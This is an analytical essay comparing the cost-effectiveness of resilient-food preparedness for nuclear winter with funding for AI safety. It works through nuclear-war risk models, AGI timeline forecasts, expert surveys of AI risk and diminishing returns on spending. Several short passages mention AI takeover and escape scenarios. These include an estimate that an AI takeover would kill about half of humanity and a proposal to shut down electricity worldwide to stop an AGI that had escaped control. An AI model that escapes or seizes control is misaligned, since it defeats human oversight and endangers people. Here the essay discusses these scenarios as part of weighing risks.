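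The same research can be used to check the S model's estimate for smaller disasters. Xia and colleagues note that a 7% fall in world yields would be larger than any since records began in 1961. In the S model, the chance of a 10% shortfall is 3% a year. If that were right, the chance of having none from 1961 to 2022 would have been only about 16%. Updating a uniform prior on those 61 years without a shortfall, as the paper does with years without nuclear war, gives an annual chance of about 1.6%. Using that figure would reduce the S model's value for food by a little more than a quarter.

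### How much would be lost for good

The three estimates of the long-term loss from a full-scale war (42% in the survey, 30% from 80,000 Hours in 2016 and 7% from Sandberg) all include extinction. But most of the loss has to come from outcomes other than extinction, because there are good reasons to think some people would survive.

Radiation is one of the less likely ways for nuclear war to cause extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues note that most of the radioactive material rains out within days, and that people never stopped living in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They suggest that humanity could instead die out if hunter-gatherers starved because they had no stored food, while people in rich countries used up their stores and never learned to live without farms. This would have to happen everywhere, including places far from the likely targets, such as Australia and New Zealand.

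In a series of posts on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and changes the climate, as a nuclear war might. She thought it very unlikely that the survivors would die out within about a generation. Hundreds of millions of people would remain, in many places, with the tools and supplies of the dead. Even if 99.99% of people died, leaving about 800,000, she still considered extinction fairly unlikely.

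Vasco Grilo, the reviewer in the previous section who cut CEARCH's estimate, went much further and put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion. If the yearly chance of a war is 0.1%, then only about six in a billion such wars would kill everyone. That is far more confidence than the evidence can support. If a war had even a one in a million chance of causing extinction in some way his model leaves out, that alone would make the risk more than a hundred times his estimate.

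The 2022 tournament produced much higher figures. Its experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%, and the chance that they would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, at 0.55%. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that about 7% of such wars would end in extinction. The superforecasters' figures were 4% and 0.074%, which imply about 2%. The forecasters didn't estimate these ratios directly, and people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, so the ratios may well be too high. Rodriguez's reasons for expecting survivors are easier to check than any of these numbers.

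If extinction is as unlikely as she thinks, the loss depends on whether people would rebuild and what kind of society they would build. Suppose a war had a 50% chance of ending industrial civilisation everywhere, and survivors failed to rebuild it one time in ten. The loss would be 5%, close to Sandberg's figure. For the same calculation to give 42%, collapse would have to be nearly certain and survivors would have to fail to rebuild more than four times in ten. Respondents who gave high figures may have been thinking of a lasting tyranny or worse values instead, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

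This is the least tested of the three estimates because the world has never lost industrial civilisation, so nobody has seen how often people rebuild it. Earlier collapses happened in farming societies, which had less to rebuild, and they were regional, so the places that recovered could trade with and learn from others. Forecasters who are good at predicting the next six months have never had feedback on a question that takes centuries to answer. Research could still narrow the range, for example by testing how much of modern industry a small population could run, or how quickly people could restart farming without fuel. It would be much harder to test whether the survivors' values would be worse.

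### A tenfold change in each estimate

The table shows how much of the value of resilient foods would remain if one estimate fell to a tenth of its current level. The first two columns measure long-term potential, using each model's average inputs. The last column counts only the lives these foods would save after a full-scale war. The models have no separate input for whether a war would cause a famine, so the second row assumes food plans are useful only if it does.

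| Estimate cut to a tenth | S model | E model | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale war | 65% | 11% | 10% |
| Chance that the war causes a famine | 65% | 11% | 10% |
| Long-term loss from the war | 65% | 11% | 100% |
| Long-term loss from the war and from harvest shortfalls | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The third row makes little sense in the S model, because a 10% harvest failure would then destroy three times as much of the future as a full-scale nuclear war. Anyone who lowers the estimated loss from nuclear war that far should also lower the loss from a 10% harvest failure, as in the last row.

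No single cut in the table would make the next dollar do more good in AI safety than in food under either model, but several together could. For example, a donor might accept the experts' probability of war, give nuclear winter even odds, and think that both kinds of disaster would do a tenth of the lasting harm that the models assume. In the E model, her next dollar for food would then do about 0.7 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety. In the S model, it would still do about 25 times as much, almost entirely because of the smaller harvest failures.

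## AI timelines and the size of AI risk

Even if a donor accepts the food models' figures for war and famine, the value of a food plan depends on how many years of danger it would cover. Denkenberger and colleagues expect AGI to make resilient foods useless, whether it turns out badly or well. If they are right, preparedness helps only until AGI arrives, so it is less valuable if AGI comes early. AI safety work is also more valuable if AGI is dangerous. People who expect AGI soon tend to think it is dangerous too, so the same donor often has both reasons to favour AI safety.

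### What an early AGI does to the comparison

In the S model, the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war averages 0.6% and food plans stay useful for 20 years on average, so they cover about a 12% chance of war. If AGI were five years away, they would cover about 3%, and a quarter as many of the smaller harvest failures. In the published results, the 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods does six times as much good as a dollar for AI safety. With five useful years the ratio falls to

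6 × 5 ÷ 20 = 1.5

If the total risk from AI is also 25%, instead of the model's 5.4%, a dollar for AI safety does 4.6 times as much good as before, and the ratio becomes

1.5 × 5.4 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.3

AI safety is then about three times as good. Neither calculation is in the paper. Both hold everything else fixed, including the cost of the food programme, the damage from a war, the size of the AI safety field, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the field's work would avert (3%).

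The same arithmetic gives the other combinations for the 100 millionth dollar in the S model. Numbers above 1 favour resilient foods.

| Useful years before AGI | AI risk 2% | AI risk 5.4% | AI risk 10% | AI risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An early AGI lowers the estimated value of food plans more in the E model, because Sandberg assumed that they stay useful for about 75 years. If they stayed useful for only 20 years, the 100 millionth dollar would do about equal good in the two fields, even at the original AI risk. With five years and a 25% AI risk, it would do about 17 times as much good in AI safety.

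It is harder for AI safety to come out ahead on the next dollar spent. Even with a five-year AI timeline and a 25% AI risk, that dollar does about 22 times as much good when spent on resilient foods as on AI safety in the S model, and 1.4 times as much in the E model. These figures assume that less than $1 million has already been spent on resilient foods. If the true amount is $5 million, the ratios fall to about 4 and 0.3, which puts AI safety ahead in the E model.

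All of these numbers are based on the published ratios, which are much lower than the models' average inputs imply, possibly because a few extreme draws inflate the estimate for AI safety. With average inputs, the S model's starting ratio of food to AI safety is about 14 times as high, and the 0.3 in the bottom corner of the table becomes about 4.5. A donor who expects a dangerous AGI in five years therefore has a good but not decisive case against spending the full $100 million on food.

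### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI differ by about twenty years, partly because forecasters define it differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It asked when most of a standing panel would agree that AGI existed, meaning a commercial AI system that:

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks
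- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those answers imply roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within 20 years. A food plan that would otherwise last 20 years would last about 17 on average, and the S model's ratio would fall only from 6 to about 5.

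The panel may underestimate the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. In May, METR, which measures this, put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. But success at software tasks is only weak evidence of when AI will outperform people in every office job.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. One milestone it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group expects its closest equivalent to AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually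 all cognitive tasks, to come later.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. One of its three forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any government intervention that slows it.

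Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. He estimates a speed-up of 2 times today, which is a gain of 1 over unaided work. He thinks the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, or a gain of 19. Then

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which leads to the spring of 2028. The present speed-up is uncertain, though. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the same sum would take about 44 months and end in 2030.

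Such forecasts also change quickly. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI or something close to it was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A few months later his timelines were getting shorter again. For a donor who expects food plans to be useful for only five years, a change of that size alters the plans' value by more than half.

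People who lead work on existential risk give dates between those of these two groups. In February 2026, 59 of them answered a survey before a conference, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. AGI here meant technology that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025, whether or not employers had adopted it. Several said they gave later dates because this definition included manual jobs.

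None of these milestones marks exactly when food plans would stop being useful. Even after an AI company had replaced its programmers, someone would still have to build the greenhouses and sugar factories to feed a country in a nuclear winter. If the plans did become worthless on the day an Automated Coder arrived, they would still be useful for an average of five or six of the 20 years under Halstead's odds, because he gives a one in five chance that it arrives after 2035. The five years in the worked example are therefore close to the shortest period that any of these forecasts supports.

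A deliberate slowdown in AI development would lengthen the time food plans stay useful. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. If food plans stayed useful until then, that would be about 14 years, and the S model's ratio would be about 4 at the original AI risk. A delay would also give safety researchers more time.

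### How dangerous forecasters think AI is

The models' AI risk of 5.4% comes partly from an estimate of total existential risk over the next century, which averages 16%, the same as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues took their upper bound of 50% from the astronomer Martin Rees. They note that a poll on the forecasting website Metaculus, with 740 predictions, gave much lower numbers.

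More recent figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed its panel in May and June. It asked about an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert answered:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
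| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The table's estimates could be higher or lower than the existential risk. They include catastrophes that kill a tenth of people, from which humanity might recover, but leave out cases where AI takes permanent control without killing that many. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

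Still, a donor can use the experts' figures as a rough guide. If progress is slow, with a 2% risk and 20 useful years, the 100 millionth dollar in the S model does about 16 times as much good in food as in AI safety. If progress is rapid, with a 10% risk and five useful years, it does 0.8 times as much. A donor who thinks the two cases are equally likely should average the years (12.5) and the risks (6%) before calculating the ratio, which gives about 3.4. She should not average the two ratios, because each compares food with a different value for AI safety. She would need to be fairly confident of rapid progress for AI safety to be the better choice.

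The 59 leaders were far more pessimistic. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. This estimate covers every cause. If nearly all of the risk comes from AI and AGI arrives in 2033, the S model's ratio is about 0.45. The organisers had invited people who already worked on existential risk, and one critic thought the group represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the link was weak.

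The 2022 forecasting tournament described in an EA Forum post included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, roughly half the chance they gave for nuclear weapons. Individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after excluding seven people who answered zero.

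Part of this gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters also made up nine of the eleven sceptics in a 2023 debate described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Track records do not yet show whether to trust experts or superforecasters more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well. Those questions covered three years at most, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100. People's answers to questions about tiny probabilities also depend heavily on wording. The general public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one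 wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

### Whether an early AGI really favours AI safety

A short deadline hurts safety research too. The AI model counts the cost of a researcher's whole career, and most of that career would come too late if AGI arrived in five years. The donor could then stop paying the salary, but would never get the work of the researcher's most experienced years. If the shorter deadline meant that doubling AI safety work averted 1% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, the ratio in the worked example would rise from 0.3 back to about 1. However, a shorter deadline also leaves less total work before AGI, so each extra year of research is a larger share of it and may matter more.

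Preparedness might produce results faster because experts in fields such as biofuel could start work quickly. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that getting ready one year sooner would add an average of 0.2% to humanity's long-term potential in the S model and 0.008% in the E model. Doubling all AI safety work would add about 0.16%, based on the AI model's average inputs.

But food research also takes time. If the programme needed three of the five years before AGI, only two useful years would remain, and the ratio would be 0.6 even at the original AI risk. Short timelines therefore favour the quickest steps, such as telling national leaders about resilient foods, over pilot plants that engineers have yet to design.

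The years just before AGI may also be more dangerous than usual, for the reasons given earlier in the discussion of AI and nuclear war. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. Panel members most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, which resemble the causes of a loss of industry. But an event at that threshold would be far smaller than the catastrophes in the food and industry models.

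AGI might not make people safe from other disasters, either. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that even an AGI with the right goals could speed up the invention of dangerous technologies before people had learned to cooperate better. If half of the danger that food plans address remained after AGI arrived in five years, a 20-year plan would be worth

5 + 15 × 0.5 = 12.5

full years, and the S model's ratio would be about 3.8 instead of 1.5.

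The expert panel's answers fit this view. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, roughly 30% of the total risk, which also leaves about 5% for everything else. Subtracting medians is crude, but if these experts thought AGI would remove most other risks, the remainder should be much smaller in the rapid-progress scenario, where AGI-like systems exist by 2030.

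In 2026, Denkenberger thought shorter AI timelines had not changed the comparison much, even for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on resilience. One reason is that he believes the yearly risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics have risen because of the war in Ukraine and AI. The other is that his papers valued AI safety work after $3 billion of spending, and he now expects the total to be much higher, especially if it includes the pay of safety staff at AI companies.

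Higher spending on AI safety could offset a short timeline. Under logarithmic returns, if total spending reached $12 billion instead of $3 billion, the next dollar would do a quarter as much good, cancelling the fall from 20 useful years to five. If the donor also raised their estimate of AI risk from 5.4% to 25%, spending would have to reach about $56 billion to offset both changes. Doubling the yearly risks that food plans address would halve either figure. Denkenberger's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a donor who still accepts the original AI risk, but much harder to defend for one who has raised it to 25%.

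He also pointed out that the Impact List's figure of $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million cut in AI risk is close to the papers' median of $2.5 million. This supports the papers' estimate for AI safety but does not test their estimate for food.

### How one catastrophe changes the odds of another

Denkenberger and colleagues treat war and AI as if they happened in two separate universes, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Anyone who survives a nuclear war may still face a dangerous AGI later. If AI would destroy a share A of humanity's potential and other disasters a share N, what remains is

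(1 − A) × (1 − N)

Preventing the other disasters is therefore worth N × (1 − A), and preventing the AI catastrophe is worth A × (1 − N).

The correction is small for moderate risks. If AI risk is 25%, preparedness is worth three-quarters of what it would be if AI were harmless. The S model's expected loss from nuclear war over 20 years is about 5%, so AI safety keeps 95% of its value. But for someone who puts AI risk at 90%, preparedness keeps only a tenth of its value, because most of the people it saved would lose their future to AI anyway.

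Success in AI safety therefore also makes preparedness more valuable. If safety work cut that 90% risk to 45%, the chance of getting past AGI and the share of its value that preparedness keeps would both rise from 10% to 55%. A donor who thinks AI is very dangerous has a strong reason to fund AI safety first, but she should reconsider preparedness if the danger falls.

A catastrophe could also change when AGI arrives. A nuclear war might cause a collapse that prevented anyone from ever building it, and Denkenberger and colleagues do not say whether that would be good or bad for humanity's future. A reader of the draft paper on loss of industry thought a collapse might help because losing supercomputers would slow AI development much more than it would slow safety research. The reader also thought a delay of a thousand years would hardly matter compared with everything humanity could do afterwards.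 The reader suggested hiding a supercomputer in a time capsule, in case people solved AI safety in the meantime, but warned against giving anyone a reason to cause a collapse deliberately.

One author replied that a benefit was possible, and that the model could include it as part of moral hazard. But a long delay would leave people exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids. If cities disappeared, nobody would work on AI safety. Without industry, society could support far fewer researchers, who would be doing mathematics on paper. Much current alignment research consists of experiments on large models, so it would stop when AI development did.

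If AI risk is 25%, the delay caused by a nuclear war would have to cut that risk to about 19% to offset Sandberg's 7% loss of long-term potential. Even removing AI risk completely would not offset the survey's average loss of 42%. This calculation counts only long-term potential, not the billions of people who would die. It also assumes that survivors would handle AGI better the second time, although they might be poorer, more hostile to one another and more willing to take risks.

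The effect on survivors' values is just as uncertain. If a war spread bad values, AGI might make them permanent. But according to the paper on loss of industry, a collapse would delay AGI considerably, so those values might fade before anyone could build it. They would have much less time to fade if industry survived the war.

The same paper mentions that people might deliberately shut down electricity worldwide to stop an AGI that had escaped their control. With only a few months of stored food and no plan for farming without fuel, leaders might hesitate to order the shutdown until it was too late. Plans for surviving a loss of industry would make the threat of a shutdown more credible and an actual shutdown less deadly.

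## What another dollar buys on each side

Extra spending on a large risk can still be a poor use of money if it barely reduces that risk. In the published models, much of the advantage of resilient foods comes from assuming that people have spent very little on them and that returns fall steadily as spending grows. The models also assume that the work would succeed.

### How quickly returns fall

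Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the value of another dollar for AI safety after $3 billion has been spent. If total spending reaches $30 billion before dangerous systems arrive, logarithmic returns make the next dollar worth a tenth as much. The 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods would then do 60 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety in the S model, up from six times, and 40 times as much in the E model, up from four.

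Estimates can easily overlook this fall in value. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* estimates what one researcher achieves by dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. One reader thought 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. If so, an additional researcher achieves less than the average one.

Bates, the most critical of the Unjournal's reviewers, doubted that spending on resilient foods has logarithmic returns. As he read the model, the money pays for inventing a food that people could produce in a catastrophe. A partly finished invention would be useless, so spending would achieve nothing until it reached about $86 million, when it would deliver the full benefit. A donor with $1 million would be wasting it unless others supplied the rest.

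Denkenberger and colleagues replied that research, planning and piloting are separate steps, and that the early ones are cheap and make success more likely. For example, researchers had recently made progress in identifying which foods are most cost-effective and could feed many people. This is a good answer for the cheapest steps, such as telling national leaders that the foods exist. But respondents to the survey behind the S model were asked about a single job costing about $100 million, so they never said how much of the benefit would come from the first million.

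Bates's objection is also weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere up to $100 million, each dollar has the same chance of completing the work, so the next dollar is worth as much as the average one. By the published ratios, the next dollar is then 20 times as good as a dollar for AI safety in the S model and 10 times as good in the E model, instead of 400 and 100 times.

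Sandberg's inputs to the E model fit the logarithmic rule badly. Going from $1 million to $40 million takes 5.3 doublings, so if the programme averts 20% of the loss from a nuclear war, each doubling, including the second million dollars, should avert about 3.8%. But Sandberg thought that ALLFED's work so far, done for a little under $1 million, averted only 0.4%. With diminishing returns, the second million cannot avert nine times as much as the first. If it also averted 0.4%, the next dollar would be about ten times as good as a dollar for AI safety in the E model, not 100 times. The survey's answers are more consistent, with 4.5% for the second million and 4% for the earlier work.

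### Whether $86 million is enough

Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could avert about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. (The S model's averages are $80 million and 30%.) He could find no allowance in the model for spreading the knowledge or for the raw materials to grow the foods, and the model seemed to assume that food distribution systems would certainly survive the war.

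Denkenberger and colleagues answered that the figure covers only work done before a disaster, and that this work would probably make feeding people afterwards cheaper than relying on stored food. But they agreed that the estimate was "likely low" and said they had since raised their own, without giving a new figure.

One part of the cost could be enormous. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a short investigation that Marie Buhl wrote in 2022, lists ALLFED's cost estimates as:

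- $1 million to $30 million for planning
- $10 million to $100 million for research
- $10 million to $100 million for development
- $10 billion to $100 billion for training

The first three add up to about $90 million on average, so the $86 million cannot include much of the training. "Billion" may be a mistake for "million". If it is not, a programme that trained people in advance would cost more than a hundred times the amount Bates thought was too low.

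If the programme cost ten times as much as the models assume and achieved the same, the value of the next dollar would hardly change under logarithmic returns. It would still do about 260 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the S model, and 60 times as much in the E model. But the last dollar of the programme would do only 0.4 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the S model, and 0.25 times as much in the E model. The higher cost would therefore weaken the case for the full programme much more than the case for starting it.

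### What people spend now

Philanthropists gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1.8 billion in 2026. At the 2026 rate, they would take more than 15 years to spend $30 billion. Companies and governments also pay for safety work, but there is no reliable public total for either.

Company spending is especially hard to count because the same work often makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Denkenberger would count the full pay of companies' safety staff, including shares. The Impact List gives work inside AI companies a weight of 0.3. As an invented example, if the companies together employed 1,000 safety staff at $1 million a year each, that pay would add $1 billion to the yearly total, or $300 million at the 0.3 weight.

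Nobody seems to have published a total for food and infrastructure preparedness either. SFF's recommendations for ALLFED and Coefficient Giving's grant to Pennsylvania State University have totaled more than $5 million since 2017. ALLFED asked for less than $1 million in each of its 2025 appeals. So direct spending on food for a global catastrophe is probably no more than a few million dollars a year, hundreds of times less than philanthropists alone spend on AI safety.

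A broader definition would shrink that gap. Denkenberger and colleagues note that the world spent $47 billion on agricultural research in 2016. If one dollar in a thousand of that year's research would help in a nuclear winter, the total spent so far would rise by $47 million, and the next dollar would be worth about a tenth of what it would be worth if the total were $5 million. Infrastructure is even harder to count. Hospitals buy generators and utilities buy spare parts for ordinary power cuts, and some of that equipment would also be useful in a global loss of industry.

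### The published estimates in one unit

Several people have estimated the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, or provided figures that convert to it. A basis point is 10⁻⁴, so a benefit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of long-term potential per dollar means

10⁻⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) = $500,000 per basis point.

A price for lowering the risk by one in a million has to be multiplied by 100. For the 2022 models, the table uses medians, which for a lognormal distribution are the square root of the 5th percentile times the 95th. In the S model, for example, the median is

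√(2 × 10⁻¹² × 2 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar.

| Estimate | Original figure | Cost per basis point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, S model, average dollar | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar | $1.6 million | $50,000 to $50 million |
| Food, E model, average dollar | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar | $0.65 million | $125,000 to $3.3 million |
| Food pilots, Buhl | $260 million per 0.01% | $260 million | $2.2 million to $2.7 billion |
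| AI safety, 2022 models | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar | $220 million | $10 million to $5 billion |
| AI safety, Impact List | $1.2 million per one in a million | $120 million | not given |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | $200 trillion per world saved | $20 billion | not given |

Buhl's range is a 70% interval, and the 2022 models' ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Denkenberger's own figure for the AI median equals $250 million per basis point, which is close to the table's. The models measure the share of long-term potential lost, which includes partial losses as well as existential catastrophes, so the conversion is approximate.

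The table may also explain why the authors' reply to Bates gave two conflicting medians for food. The first, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar ($500,000 per basis point), is close to the E model's median. The second, 500 basis points per $1 billion ($2 million per basis point), is close to the S model's, so the authors may have mixed up the two models. Using the first figure, food would be 40,000 times as cost-effective as Open Philanthropy's last dollar, instead of the 10,000 times they reported.

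Neither comparison is very informative about AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who gave the $200 trillion figure while at Open Philanthropy, seems to have based it on research to speed up the response to new diseases. She regarded it as a conservative estimate of what a very large amount of money could achieve, not as the price of the best work available.

### How low a price has to be

Buhl's estimate of $260 million per basis point passed the main bar her team used in 2022, $500 million, but failed the stricter one of $100 million. When she published the estimate, she warned that the funding situation had changed and that the bars were probably out of date. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) supported funding work at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was solid, and leaned towards paying about $300 million if the work was urgent.

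Funders may not apply such thresholds very strictly. Sempere (2026) published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an old review of ways to set them. He said he could no longer produce work like it because funding institutions were too idiosyncratic for the effort to seem worthwhile.

Governments would pay much higher prices to reduce these risks if they valued them as they value others. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones points out that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

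If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting extinction risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion for the whole population. That is more than a thousand times what the same reduction costs in Buhl's estimate for food or the Impact List's estimate for AI safety. If either estimate is roughly right, governments should be paying for both kinds of work. Donors have to choose between them only because their money is limited.

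### Why outside estimates are closer together

Outsiders estimate the cost per basis point at $260 million for food and $120 million for AI safety, about a factor of two apart. The authors' medians for the two are more than a hundred times apart. Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the food estimates. Buhl's is about 160 times the S model's and 400 times the E model's, while the AI estimates in the table differ by less than a factor of two.

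Buhl thought the main reason was disagreement over how much of humanity's future a nuclear war would destroy. The survey answers behind the S model ranged from 1% to 90%, while she put the existential risk from a full-scale war at 0.12% to 2%. She considered mainly the effects of food shortages, and suspected that the respondents had considered every effect of a war. She also left out 10% harvest shortfalls, assuming that their existential risk was trivial, and was two to five times less optimistic about how much a food project would help.

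Her own estimate may be too pessimistic, though. She put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.18%, and guessed that successful pilots would remove 5–30% of it and had a 15–60% chance of succeeding. She put the cost at $10 million to $100 million. The midpoints of those ranges give

0.0018 × 0.175 × 0.375 ≈ 0.00012

or 1.2 basis points for $55 million. That is about $47 million per basis point, not $260 million. The computer model probably gives a higher price because it divides the cost by the benefit in every draw, so a draw with almost no benefit produces an enormous price. Buhl got different results each time she reran it, some of them negative, so she took the median of 11 positive ones.

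With average inputs, AI safety costs almost $60 million per basis point in the 2022 models, which is close to $47 million. So even someone who accepts Buhl's low estimate of the damage from a nuclear war could reasonably consider food and AI safety equally good. That comparison still uses the cost of AI safety after only $3 billion of spending. It also uses the average dollar spent on a large set of food pilots, and the first dollars might do more.

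Other estimates are less favourable to food. The Impact List's AI-generated rating of ALLFED assumes that a donation to it does a third as much good as the same amount spent on Buhl's pilots, which implies $780 million per basis point. Denkenberger objected that ALLFED has received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than Buhl estimated, and that ALLFED now plans much cheaper pilots with a similar effect.

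The site's figure for AI safety is also less certain than it looks. According to *Introducing Impact List*, the estimates rest mostly on research by AI models, and the site does not yet distinguish the next dollar from the average one. It also ignores any effect a gift has on how much other donors give. If $120 million per basis point is an average over past spending, the next dollar in a fast-growing field probably achieves less than that average.

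A commenter on Buhl's post had tried to estimate the benefit of food work without estimating its cost. By that estimate, completely preventing food shocks from sunlight-loss catastrophes worldwide until 2100 would add about 38 basis points to humanity's potential. The S model's $80 million programme is supposed to add almost 400, although it prevents only part of the loss. If complete prevention cost $100 million, each of the commenter's basis points would cost about $2.6 million, close to the authors' medians. If it cost $10 billion, each would cost about $260 million, the same as Buhl's estimate.

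The commenter's range for food work is a loss of 74 basis points to a gain of 201, so the work might do harm. Preventing food shocks in only one country looked harmful for 59 of the 145 countries studied, because it would give more influence over the future to countries with weaker institutions and less education. This is a very speculative reason not to prevent starvation, and the commenter acknowledged significant uncertainty about it, but it is a reason to question the authors' decision to leave possible harm out of their model.

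### Evidence that preparedness would work

The strongest evidence for resilient foods is about what is technically possible. *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries* compares existing factories with a design for a plant that makes sugar from wood and other plant fibre. Pulp and paper mills already have 85% of the main components, biorefineries that process sugarcane or corn have just over 60%, and breweries have 38%. These comparisons are theoretical, and converting a real mill might reveal problems they miss.

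*Seaweed as a resilient food solution in nuclear winter* reports a computer simulation in which seaweed could still grow in tropical oceans after a nuclear war. In another modelling study, not yet peer reviewed, Garcia and colleagues find that moving crops to more suitable places would roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have begun growing crops in chambers that imitate nuclear-winter conditions, but those trials will provide only a first data point.

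Some of the missing tests would not need advanced technology. Buhl thought greenhouses, seaweed and protein extracted from leaves would be the most useful to pilot, because they are simple and a pilot could show how fast production can expand. ALLFED estimates that greenhouses could supply at best about a third of the world's food after a year. Buhl gave lower priority to making food from natural gas or plant fibre, partly because companies already run plants or pilots for some of these processes.

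ALLFED's newer research also supports Bates's doubt that everything else would keep working. In one study, a war between the United States and Russia destroys 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, but the damage to supply chains could cut world industrial output by 25%. In another, frost in a severe nuclear winter freezes up to nine million kilometres of city water pipes and could cut off water to more than two billion people. ALLFED has studied how to protect the pipes, but there are only enough heating cables for a fraction of them. Food plans would therefore have to include water and spare parts, which is another reason to expect a higher cost.

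There is less evidence that governments will adopt such plans. In 2025 ALLFED assessed Singapore's exposure to food shocks for its government, discussed extreme risks with Brazilian officials for the first time, and worked with the University of Tokyo to reach Japanese policymakers. Garcia and colleagues do not report that any of these governments has adopted a plan for a sunlight-loss catastrophe. CEARCH gave a policy campaign a 24% chance of success.

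Leaders might also ignore a plan when a crisis comes. Farmers and food companies could resist giving animal feed to people, and moving crops on a large scale would require countries to keep trading. Plans that take effect automatically, such as the American biofuel rule ALLFED is promoting, are less vulnerable to this, although Congress or a president could still cancel that rule.

A donor must also decide whether ALLFED is the right group to do the work. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) put his own numbers into the 2018 version of the food model. He got about a 50% chance that the next dollar does more good in food than in AI safety, compared with ALLFED's 95%. For the full $100 million, he got a 15% chance, compared with ALLFED's estimate of about 60%. He trusted the 50% but thought the 15% was too low.

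Sempere thought the case for having an organisation in this area was relatively solid, but he was less sure about ALLFED itself. Some colleagues had told him it was not particularly competent or that its research was weak. He had also asked about its staff and budget and received no answer. He wanted independent experts to assess the work, and warned that his own earlier evaluations had contained significant mistakes.

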